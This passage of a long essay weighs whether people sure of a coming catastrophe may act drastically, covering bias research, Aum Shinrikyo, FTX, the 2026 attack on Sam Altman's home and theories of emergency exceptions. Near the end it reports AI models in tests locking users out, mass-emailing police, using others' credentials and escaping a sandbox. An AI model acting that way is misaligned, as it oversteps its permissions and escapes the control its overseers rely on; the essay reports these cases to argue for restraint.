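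The evidence for moral licensing, the idea that doing good makes people feel entitled to do wrong, is weaker still. In a 2009 experiment by Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin with 46 students, those asked to write about themselves using flattering words then gave an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $2.71 for those who used neutral words. Irene Blanken and colleagues failed three times to reproduce such results. Their 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies still found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small, but researchers publish successes more readily than failures. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to about zero. This evidence is too weak to rely on licensing as an explanation for why a generous person would commit fraud.

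The evidence for overconfidence has held up much better. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 20 of the 1,000 ranges should have missed the answer, but 426 did. Later researchers have found the same overconfidence many times, although its size varies with the questions and how they are asked. People also overrate their own virtue. In Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay's *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), almost all of the 270 participants rated themselves as more moral than the average person, and by more than they could justify from what they knew about themselves and others.

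Group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way become more extreme by talking to one another, is also well established. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, into small groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder participants became more liberal and the Colorado Springs participants more conservative, even in anonymous answers. Members of like-minded groups hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they want to be at least as committed as their friends. Jessica Keating, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd reported in 2016 that people underestimate this effect, partly because they remember their earlier opinions as more extreme than they were.

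Discussion doesn't always make people more extreme, though. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues gathered a representative sample of more than 500 American voters for a weekend of discussion, with trained moderators and balanced briefing papers. On the most divisive questions, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. So a believer's friends are a safeguard only if some of them disagree and feel able to argue.

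No one in these experiments was asked to consider killing people or defrauding them of billions. The experiments show errors that are common in ordinary conditions, and we can only guess how large those errors would be in an emergency. The most useful result for a believer may be a remedy that Babcock and her colleagues tested in a further study of the road-accident case. When they asked participants to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

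### Whether self-distrust favours doing nothing

Fear and comfort distort judgement too. A person who does nothing keeps their job, their friends and their freedom, and can call this prudence. People also tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by failing to act. Psychologists call this omission bias, and a 2022 meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman found a moderate effect. In a field experiment, the economist Steven Levitt invited people who couldn't decide about a major change, such as leaving a job or a partner, to let a coin toss decide, and recorded more than 20,000 tosses. Those whose toss came up in favour of the change were more likely to make it and reported being happier six months later, which suggests that many people are too cautious about their own lives.

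Yudkowsky accepts that the right correction for bias depends on which way a person's judgement is likely to be skewed. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he imagines minds that exaggerate the harm their own self-serving acts do to others. They would need the opposite rule, "the ends do not prohibit the means", or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. For them, taking a little too much would be the safer mistake.

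Whether distrust of one's own motives favors action or restraint depends on the situation. An engineer who knows that a shuttle is unsafe can protect their career by keeping quiet, so the comfortable thought that someone else has probably checked deserves suspicion. In that case, self-distrust is a reason to speak up. People close to committing a drastic act are in a different position. Fear and comfort keep nearly everyone who shares their beliefs from getting as far as making plans, so the few who have made plans are unlikely to be too timid.

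### A closed group with a prophecy

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement that began as a yoga school in 1984. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a catastrophic war. He first taught that Aum could avert or limit the war if enough people followed him, and later that only his followers would survive. In March 1995 members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton titled his study of the group *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), echoing the sentence from Ben Tre.

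Ian Reader describes in *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000) how the violence began years earlier, inside the movement. A follower died during harsh religious training in 1988, and the leaders hid the death because publicity would have harmed their mission of salvation. The next year they killed a member who knew about it and wanted to leave. Later in 1989, by then hiding two deaths, they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son.

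Asahara justified this by teaching that a spiritually advanced person could do a victim a kindness by killing them, because it sent their soul to a better rebirth. This belief turns H, the harm in the believer's calculation, into a benefit, so the calculation can't come out against killing. Full-time members gave up their property and cut off their families, which left them with few people who could object. When all 25 of Aum's candidates lost in the 1990 parliamentary election, Asahara blamed fraud instead of doubting himself.

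Aum is an imperfect example for the duty of conservatism, because its leaders were not simply trying to avert a catastrophe. The police were about to raid the group's buildings in March 1995, and the subway attack seems to have been an attempt to stop them. By then the leaders would have found it hard to separate saving the world from saving Aum, which is the confusion one would expect if the corrupted-hardware argument is right. But most closed communities with a prophecy, like Dorothy Martin's, harm hardly anyone outside them.

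### Betting the world ten times

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he wanted to earn as much as possible to give it away. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on a podcast about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the doubling really added as much value as the world already had. When Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, until nothing was left, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

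Let the world's starting value be 1. One bet has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, a gain of 2 per cent. After ten bets, the expected value is

1.02^10 ≈ 1.22

But anything is left only if all ten bets succeed, and the probability of that is

0.51^10 ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 per cent

If 840 worlds each played ten times, about one would survive, with 1,024 times its original value, and the rest would be gone. The average would be 1.22 times the original value, though no world would end up with that amount.

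Someone who simply maximises expected value should play the eleventh round and every round after that. Expected value is a good guide when a person makes many small, separate bets, because the gains and losses average out, but here a single loss ends the game. The stricter form of the duty mentioned earlier, which forbids staking everything on a great bet, rules out even the first round. The player also has to be sure that the odds are 51 per cent, because at 49 per cent the expected value after ten bets falls to 0.82.

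FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and about $8 billion was missing. Much of it had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit a morality based on results. She had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, which gave her some reason to blame him, but her account agrees with what he told Cowen. Most customers have since become entitled to at least what their accounts were worth in dollars the day FTX went bankrupt, but they missed a large rise in cryptocurrency prices.

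This doesn't prove that a philosophy of risk caused the fraud, since many people commit fraud without one. Shortly after the collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed with the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk of ethics had been mostly, though not entirely, a front. The act that was supposed to help the world had also made him rich, famous and influential, and he may not have known how much each motive mattered. The clearest warning came from several early Alameda employees who quit in 2018. *Time* reported in 2023 that they had told leaders of the effective altruism movement that he was untrustworthy.

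### The attack of 10 April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate. No one was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", which advocated killing the heads of AI companies. It allegedly ended with a letter telling Altman that, if he lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine". According to a federal complaint quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he also wrote of "our impending extinction".

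The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. California has brought eight more charges, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. According to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026), the state charges carry 19 years to life. Moreno-Gama denied them all on 5 May.

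Moreno-Gama's lawyer, Diamond Ward, says he was in a mental health crisis and had no desire to harm anyone. She told AP that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes her calling the case "a property crime at best". At a bail hearing described in Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, she said he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor replied that he had planned the attack for weeks and that only luck had prevented deaths. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that he might be seriously ill, but kept him in custody to protect the public.

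Two campaign groups had come across him online. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that in the weeks before the attack he had posted on a discussion server run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI said that anyone could join the server and that he was not a formal member. Its head, Maxime Fournes, called the attack "the opposite of everything we stand for". Stop AI said that earlier in the year he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Moderators told him it would, and he stopped posting. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence and had removed its co-founders the previous year over "provocative statements regarding violence".

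Stop AI's rule was reasonable, and it kept the forum from becoming a place to plan violence. But it ended the conversation with someone who had just given others reason to worry about him. A moderator could enforce the ban and still write to him privately or tell someone able to help, though nobody can know whether that would have changed anything.

The attack began a dispute about whether warnings of extinction radicalise people. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*, said such rhetoric had radicalised Moreno-Gama and "radicalizes the most vulnerable individuals". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the rhetoric of those who want to pause or stop AI had always had the potential to cause violence. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some criticisms of AI were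 not responsible and had consequences. His colleague Jason Wolfe objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", but later said Lehane's full remarks had given him a different impression. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said violence would not help and she hoped the episode would lead everyone to listen to the public.

If prosecutors have described the writings correctly, the warnings shaped what Moreno-Gama feared, but that doesn't show that they made him violent. Many people have read the same warnings without attacking anyone, and a person with psychosis may form a delusion from whatever alarming ideas are around. The Straits Times also reports that, days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots through the door of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, leaving a note against data centres. Hostility to AI evidently has sources besides the fear of extinction. Still, people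 who publish such warnings know that some of their readers will be ill or desperate. They can say how uncertain they are, explain why violence would fail and describe something lawful to do, without playing down the danger.

It is not clear whether anyone helped with the attack. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were trying to identify a woman who had called Moreno-Gama's hotel on his behalf. A phone call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), Moreno-Gama's lawyer said at a court appearance on 8 July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which sends some defendants to treatment instead of trial,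 but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to examine whether the evidence justified a trial.

### Signs an adviser can look for

Friends and relatives often have a chance to notice that someone is planning an attack. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people who had committed or planned terrorist acts alone or nearly alone. About 64 per cent had told family or friends of their intention. The study had no comparison group of people who held similar views and did nothing, so it can't show which signs predict violence.

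Even good warning signs would produce many false alarms. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who fear a catastrophe is seriously considering a drastic act, and that a set of signs appears in 80 per cent of those people and 5 per cent of the others. Fewer than one in sixty of the people who show the signs would be considering such an act, so the signs justify a conversation but not an accusation. But if someone says they intend to hurt people, the adviser should contact the emergency services and not rely on talking them out of it.

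The adviser should first ask whether the believer is keeping the plan secret, and from whom. Whistleblowers and dissidents may have good reasons for secrecy, and hiding a plan from a hostile employer is ordinary caution. But someone who also hides it from friends who share their fears probably expects those friends to object, and may already know what they would say.

Isolation can be hard to recognise in a person with a busy social life, because a close group can itself be cut off from other people. Aum's members, for example, were rarely alone. An adviser might ask when the believer last changed their mind about something important because of someone outside the group, and what happened to the people who left.

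Urgency is a warning sign when the deadline is vague or keeps moving. Some emergencies are real, such as a dam that may burst tonight. But a believer who says there is no time to consult anyone should be able to say what will happen, on what day, and why spending an hour on the phone first would make it worse. Sleeplessness, or a sudden change in how fast someone talks and makes decisions, may be a symptom of illness, which calls for a doctor.

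Believers may also give themselves a special role, saying that only they understand the danger or that history or God has chosen them. Occasionally one person really is in a unique position, for example as the only engineer on duty, but then the reason is usually ordinary and easy to check. The claim is more worrying when it depends on the believer's exceptional insight or courage, and when the plan would also make them powerful or famous.

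The last question is what evidence would change the believer's mind. A good answer is something that could realistically happen soon, such as a failed prediction or an objection from a particular expert. If the believer treats a quiet year as proof that the danger is hidden, and criticism as proof that the critics are afraid or corrupt, no evidence can count against the plan. The adviser can ask the believer to write down an answer now, with a date, and to agree to do nothing before that date.

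## Fixed prohibitions and exceptions for emergencies

Someone may answer an adviser's questions honestly, allow for their own motives, and still conclude that a drastic act is right. They can then act on that conclusion or keep to a rule they adopted earlier, such as never killing an innocent person. One reason to keep to the rule is that people who do terrible things for a good cause usually think their case is special. Deciding each case on its merits still sounds more reasonable, because a rule made in advance takes no account of what is special about the case.

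### What makes an act right and how to decide

Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall, seems to have no place for fixed prohibitions. Critics object that this makes it easy to abuse, since anyone can claim that an atrocity serves the greater good. *The Abusability Objection* (Chappell, 2023) replies that these critics overlook the difference between a criterion, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing what to do. A surgeon aims at the patient's health, but the operating team follows a checklist instead of asking at each step what would be healthiest, because people forget things under pressure. Likewise, if people who calculate the value of every act predictably do more harm than people who follow ordinary moral rules, utilitarians ought to follow the rules.

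The philosopher R. M. Hare had already developed this idea as two-level utilitarianism in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the critical level, people work out which acts or rules would have the best results. At the intuitive level, they apply simple rules they learned earlier and feel bad about breaking them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no selfish bias, who could rely on critical thinking alone, and a "prole" so prone to error that he would have to rely on rules alone. Real people fall in between and need critical thinking, preferably in a calm moment, to choose rules that suit the situations they are likely to meet.

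Hare also wanted people to think critically when their rules conflict or the situation is very unusual. A believer can claim both, since the rule against killing seems to conflict with a duty to save lives, and nobody has faced the end of the world before. Two-level utilitarianism therefore lets people set their rules aside most easily in the cases where the duty of conservatism matters most. Hare warned that people in a crisis lack time and information and tend to reason in their own favour. This is good advice, but the believer still has to judge whether they are in a fit state to set the rules aside.

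Chappell separates rules of thumb, which people may override when they have better information, from policies, which they follow without exception. A policy will sometimes lead to the wrong act, but it can still be the best one available if every alternative, including calculating each time, would turn out worse in practice. For example, Chappell thinks the law might still punish every torturer, even if torturing a suspect were the only way to stop a nuclear bomb from killing millions. Someone who honestly expected to save millions should be willing to go to prison, and anyone unwilling would deserve suspicion.

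That policy would deter opportunists but have little effect on a sincere believer, who would think a prison sentence trivial compared with billions of lives and might expect to die anyway. Chappell is right that people who misapply utilitarianism don't show it to be false. But a person about to commit a drastic act needs to know whether they are misapplying it, and they can't learn that from the theory.

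### Refusing to act on one's own conclusion

An ethical injunction is a rule that people follow even when they conclude that breaking it would be right, unlike a rule of thumb. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ethical Injunctions*, gives the example of never murdering an innocent person who has helped you. He argues that if you think you should, you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a case where the murder is right. One reason for such rules is that human brains, which he calls corrupted hardware, make self-serving acts seem noble. Another is that some kinds of act are "black-swan bets", which occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person never considered. Someone who lies for a good cause, for instance, has to protect the lie from every fact that might expose it, but can't know in advance which facts those are.

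The injunction seems either unreasonable or unnecessary, because a believer who knows about both problems can allow for them and recalculate. If the act still seems right, refraining looks irrational. If it no longer seems right, the believer doesn't need an injunction.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that people have to correct for self-deception with the same brain that produces it. People who can talk themselves into robbing a bank for charity can also talk themselves into thinking they have allowed enough for self-deception. He compares them to an AI under development whose goals may be faulty. Its programmers might give it a rule to shut down whenever it concludes that deceiving them is right. The shutdown has to be automatic, because an AI with faulty goals would probably decide to keep running if it could reconsider. The rule works only because the AI accepts it before the fault takes hold.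 A person can similarly settle on a rule when nothing tempts them to break it.

He also observes that people who reconsider their ethics nearly always make them looser. If they were correcting their rules impartially, some would find that the rules had been too lax. He bases this on his impression of people who came to him with clever reasons for lying or worse, and he kept no count. Believers can still ask themselves when they last decided that a rule should be stricter.

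An injunction therefore makes sense when a person's judgement about exceptions is worse than the rule. But a soldier whose army has taught him to obey every order may do better by trusting his own judgement. Yudkowsky accepts that people are not automatically "dumber than" their ethics, and he doubts that he can endorse injunctions that hold in every possible situation.

Yudkowsky even describes a case he can't bring himself to condemn. In February 1944 Knut Haukelid and his companions sabotaged a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water, which Germany needed for its nuclear research. A watchman discovered them on board and let them stay when they said they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid thanked him but didn't warn him, for fear of endangering the mission. The ferry sank, and 18 people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but the saboteurs couldn't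 know that. They had also asked their superiors in London, who knew that civilians might die and told them to go ahead. The decision therefore didn't depend on the saboteurs' judgement alone.

### A thousand people who are all convinced

Another argument for injunctions considers everyone in the believer's position at once. Suppose 1,000 people have each become convinced that a drastic act would reduce the risk of human extinction. One of them is right, and that person's act would lower the risk by 0.01 of a percentage point. The other 999 are wrong, and each of their acts would raise it by 0.0001 of a point, perhaps by discrediting people who are working on the problem. If they all act and the effects add up, the change in the risk is

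(999 × 0.0001) − 0.01 = 0.0899

The risk rises by about 0.09 percentage points, or about 7.2 million expected deaths among 8 billion people, not counting anyone the acts harm directly. If all 1,000 follow a rule against such acts, they forgo the one good act, which would have saved an expected 800,000 lives, and avoid the other 999.

A believer has reason to obey the rule even if doing so won't stop the other 999. All 1,000 feel sure, so none of them can tell from that feeling which one is right. For a person picked at random from the group, acting causes about 7,200 expected deaths, whatever the others do.

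| Assumption | Change in the risk if everyone acts who may (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One of the 1,000 is right | +0.09 |
| Ten of the 1,000 are right | −0.001 |
| One is right, and an outside test stops 95% of the mistaken acts | −0.005 |
| One is right, and the mistaken acts don't affect the risk | −0.01 |

So the case for the rule depends on numbers nobody knows. If ten of the 1,000 were right, letting everyone act would lower the risk very slightly. A test that stopped 95 per cent of the mistaken acts and none of the good ones would be better than a complete ban. But other people would have to apply it, because all 1,000 believers have already passed their own tests.

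The argument is weakest when the mistaken acts do only local harm. If each of the 1,000 acts kills ten people, and the 999 mistaken ones don't affect the risk of extinction, letting everyone act causes 10,000 deaths and saves an expected 800,000 lives. A ban would then do far more harm than good. Letting everyone act would still be the better policy if each act killed almost 800 people, or almost a million if 10 trillion future lives were at stake.

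When mistaken acts increase the danger itself, raising the stakes doesn't overturn the rule, because the harm from the mistakes grows in the same proportion. If each of the 999 mistaken acts adds more than about one chance in ten million to the risk, together they outweigh the good one. Nobody could measure an effect that small. Political violence seems likely to exceed it, since an attack can change how governments and the public treat everyone who shares the attacker's fears. But a believer planning something quiet and contained could reasonably doubt that it would add that much risk. The policy calculation doesn't support a firm prohibition on such an act, and anyone who still wants one needs a different kind of reason.

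### Prohibitions with a threshold

Deontologists hold that some acts wrong the victim and are forbidden even when they would produce better results. On this view, people killed by someone trying to avert a catastrophe have a valid complaint, even if their deaths save a larger number of others. Absolutists allow no exceptions. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but this position is much harder to accept when a catastrophe on that scale is a real possibility.

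Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that absolute prohibitions also have trouble with risk, because they can end up irrelevant to real decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. A ban on killing innocent people, for example, has to specify how likely a death must be before it applies. If it applies only when death is certain, it hardly ever applies. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive a car. If the chance must exceed 5 per cent, a person may do either of two things that each carry a 3 per cent chance of killing someone, but not both, because together they carry a chance of nearly 6 per cent.

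Threshold deontology allows an exception to a moral prohibition when the harm to be averted is great enough. Its best-known defender is the legal philosopher Michael Moore, whose view Alexander (2000) summarises and attacks in *Deontology at the Threshold*. Moore holds that nobody may torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, once enough lives are at stake.

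Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, there seems to be no reason why it shouldn't be 900 or 2,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, which he wrote with Moore, describes an even stranger result. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger. A rescuer could push one more person into danger and then be free to kill an innocent person to save them all. A threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong avoids treating every prohibition alike, but it may amount to ordinary consequentialism with extra weight on harm the agent personally causes.

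Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, answers that the threshold isn't added to the theory from outside. It is the point at which the duty to prevent deaths becomes more stringent than the duty not to kill, and the more stringent duty always wins. He had earlier compared the threshold's arbitrariness to the old puzzle about how many stones make a heap, where being unsure of the number doesn't show that heaps don't exist.

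The exact number of lives at which a prohibition gives way matters little in practice to someone trying to prevent extinction, because eight billion exceeds any threshold a deontologist is likely to propose. It matters far more whether the threshold refers to expected lives or to lives the act would very probably save. An act that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001 of a percentage point saves 80,000 expected lives, so it passes a threshold of 1,000 even though it will almost certainly make no difference. A more useful threshold would also require the act to be more likely than not to avert the catastrophe. This would forbid an act with a 40 per cent chance of saving everyone, which is a serious drawback, but few believers could honestly claim odds that good.

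### Supreme emergencies and disaster clauses

The same question arises in war about attacks on civilians. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) holds that civilians have a right not to be targeted, which soldiers must respect even at some risk to themselves. He makes an exception for what Churchill called a "supreme emergency". The danger must be so imminent that no other means of fighting is left, and it must be unusual and horrifying, such as massacre or enslavement, rather than ordinary defeat. Walzer thinks Britain's bombing of German cities met this standard from 1940 until 1942, when a Nazi victory no longer seemed likely. Most of the bombing came after that, and he considers that later bombing unjustifiable. He also thinks that leaders who rightly break the rule still bear guilt for it.

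The example is weaker than the principle. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, points out that Australia, Canada and India were helping Britain in 1940, so it didn't stand alone, and that Walzer himself admits bombing cities wasn't the only option. Bellamy argues that there are always better alternatives, because leaders can attack military targets more aggressively and accept more unintended civilian deaths. That is hard to prove for every case, but he seems to be right about this one. An official British study, the Butt Report of August 1941, found that only about one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. The bombing was therefore least effective in the period when Walzer thinks the emergency excused it.

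The philosopher Brad Hooker defends a similar exception on different grounds. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he argues that an act is wrong when it breaks the rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation learned to live by them. Those rules forbid killing and lying, but they also require people to prevent disasters, and this requirement takes priority when keeping another rule would lead to one. Hooker admits that "disaster" is vague, but his theory provides a way to decide how wide the exception should be. People who learn the exception will sometimes invoke it by mistake, and the harm from those mistakes counts against it. If 999 of every 1,000 people who invoked it were wrong and made matters worse, the best code would define disaster very narrowly or leave the decision to somebody else.

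All these views leave the believer to judge whether the exception applies. *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) discusses Stephen Nathanson's criticism of Walzer, which is that people see almost any urgent threat as a supreme emergency. Many Americans felt that way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and supporters of Osama bin Laden probably felt the same about the United States. Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* also considers whether an enemy could use the argument. C. A. J. Coady asks why Walzer reserves the exception for states. If governments may claim it, rebels, large companies and desperate individuals can ask for it too, and the more people who may claim it, the less exceptional it becomes. Coady and Nathanson both conclude that the ban on attacking civilians should be absolute.

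Primoratz would narrow the exception. Walzer sometimes describes the threat as one to a community's "survival and freedom", which could mean no more than the loss of political independence. Primoratz would consider allowing deliberate attacks on civilians only when an entire people faces extermination or expulsion from its land. In a 2013 LSE blog post, he adds that the threat must be imminent. His definition would exclude the American response to 11 September and most other false emergencies. But it does little to restrain someone who fears human extinction, since the death of everyone would count as the extermination of a people.

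Brian Orend argues that breaking the prohibition in an emergency remains wrong, but that terror may excuse the people who do it, as it might excuse someone who grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz replies that governments usually make such decisions in committee, with time to weigh the alternatives, and that a leader overcome by terror should leave the meeting. His reply also applies to someone who has spent months planning drastic action to avert a catastrophe, because they too have had time to weigh the alternatives.

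The most useful restriction is imminence, because it concerns evidence more than the size of the danger. Walzer holds that fear of a future danger isn't enough. In his discussion of preventive war, he explains that people are uneasy about fighting until someone has threatened them, because "only then can we rightly fight". A believer could adopt a stricter version and consider a drastic act only once the atrocity has begun and people who don't share the believer's theory can see it.

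### The plot of July 1944

On 20 July 1944, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in a conference room at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. It killed four people, one of them a stenographer, but Hitler survived. Stauffenberg and the other conspirators had planned to seize power in Berlin and end the war. A firing squad shot Stauffenberg that night, and the regime later executed about 200 people in connection with the plot.

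The catastrophe was already happening, so the conspirators didn't need a chain of reasoning about the future to know that the killing would continue if the regime did. Axel von dem Bussche, an officer who volunteered in 1943 to kill Hitler in a suicide attack, had watched the massacre of Jews at Dubno in Ukraine in October 1942. From May to July 1944, trains carried more than 400,000 Jews out of Hungary, most of them to Auschwitz, where the SS murdered the majority on arrival.

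It was less clear that the plot would help. British officers who were considering assassinating Hitler themselves disagreed about whether they should, because some thought he was a poor strategist and might be more useful to Germany as a martyr. The coup could also have failed after his death, or started a civil war. But ending the war early would have saved many lives. About half of Germany's military deaths in the war came after the plot failed, and huge numbers of Allied soldiers, civilians and prisoners died in that period too. Even a one-in-twenty chance of saving a million people would have meant 50,000 expected lives saved, far more than the number the bomb and the likely reprisals would have killed.

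Other officers' refusals to join were poor evidence against the plan. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein reportedly told one conspirator that Prussian field marshals do not mutiny, which was no reason to think the plot would fail. The conspirators' motives were more mixed than later memorials suggest. Some mainly wanted to save Germany from defeat, and one conspirator, the police chief Arthur Nebe, had commanded a unit that murdered tens of thousands of Jews. These are good reasons to distrust the men, but the atrocities they hoped to end were real.

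A total ban on drastic acts would have condemned the plot to kill Hitler, which is strong evidence that such a ban is too strict. The plot is much weaker evidence for an exception that lets people target the innocent. Hitler was directing the killing, so he had no claim to a civilian's immunity, and the conspirators didn't aim at the stenographer, although they must have known that others in the room would die. Stauffenberg had to break his oath and the law, but unlike the people who bombed German cities, he didn't have to make the deaths of innocent people his goal.

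Requiring the atrocity to be under way can also delay action until it is too late. Georg Elser, a carpenter, decided in the autumn of 1938 to kill Hitler because he expected him to start a war. When his bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall in November 1939, Hitler had already left, and eight other people died. The war had begun by then, but Elser had made his decision on a forecast, which proved correct. If he had waited for the invasion of Poland to start preparing, he would have lost a year. A danger such as extinction might be impossible to stop by the time everyone can see it. A believer who relies on a forecast therefore can't use Stauffenberg's justification. They need a different kind of evidence, one that would convince an informed skeptic.

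### Whether the rule is only for humans

Yudkowsky's original argument, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, did not extend the principle in its title to a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates. He wrote that he would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI with no other option killed one person to save five, though he expected it to find a better alternative. The same month, he proposed the automatic shutdown for an AI whose goals might be faulty. The two positions are consistent because the exemption applies only to an AI whose judgement people have good reason to trust. No developer can yet show that its models meet that standard, so for now they are more like the AI whose goals might be faulty.

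AI developers have taken a similar view. Anthropic's constitution lists "hard constraints", such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and tells Claude to keep to them even when it can't immediately answer an argument for an exception. The constraints limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop others, so it can always comply by refusing. The constitution also asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, and instead to object openly or decline to take part. Anthropic accepts that this will sometimes prevent a good act. One of its reasons is that copies of a model tend to make the same choices, so a single mistake may be repeated many times. OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for its models, similarly tells them not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism.

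The system cards that developers publish with new models, which report how the models behaved in tests, show why such instructions are needed. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), testers gave the model control of a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing and an instruction to take initiative. It often locked users out of their systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if someone gave the model incomplete or misleading information. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes overreach with less principled motives, such as using another person's login credentials to finish a task. According to the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), an early version broke out of an isolated test computer as a researcher had asked, then posted details of its method on public websites unprompted. In these later cases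 the models seem to have been pursuing an assigned task too eagerly, not trying to avert a catastrophe, so a rule that applies only to moral emergencies would not have covered them.

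## Acting with caution: delay, outside judges and lawful means

A person whose plan fails one of these checks may still be right about the danger, and can put the time, money and courage meant for the drastic act into alternatives. These range from waiting a month to going to jail for a peaceful protest.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered the choice between preserving land and developing it. The owner of an old forest can still build on it next year, but once it is built on, the forest can't be restored quickly. A planner who compares only the average benefits of the two uses, and ignores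 what people may learn later, will develop too much.

Suppose an act has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 1 point. Acting now is worth

0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 points

Now suppose the believer can wait a month, but the delay shrinks the act's effect by a tenth. If the month reveals whether the act would help or backfire, the believer goes ahead only if it would help, and waiting is worth

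0.6 × 0.9 = +0.54 points

If the month reveals nothing, the believer faces the same gamble with a smaller effect, and waiting is worth

0.2 × 0.9 = +0.18 points

Delaying is better than acting now only when the delay provides useful information. With 8 billion lives at stake, acting now saves an expected 16 million lives, while delaying saves an expected 43 million if it provides such information and 14 million if it doesn't.

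The believer doesn't have to learn much during the month for waiting to be the better choice. If the believer consults an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time, and follows the advice, waiting is worth +0.36 points. Even with an adviser who is right 63 per cent of the time, waiting is slightly better than acting at once. These figures leave out H, the direct harm of the act. Including H strengthens the case for waiting, because a believer who learns that the act would backfire never causes that harm.

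Waiting can also become an excuse. If each month of delay removes a tenth of the remaining benefit and the believer learns nothing, six months would reduce a benefit of +0.2 points to about +0.11. So before waiting, the believer should write down what they expect to learn, from whom and by when. If they can't think of anything, option value gives them no reason to wait.

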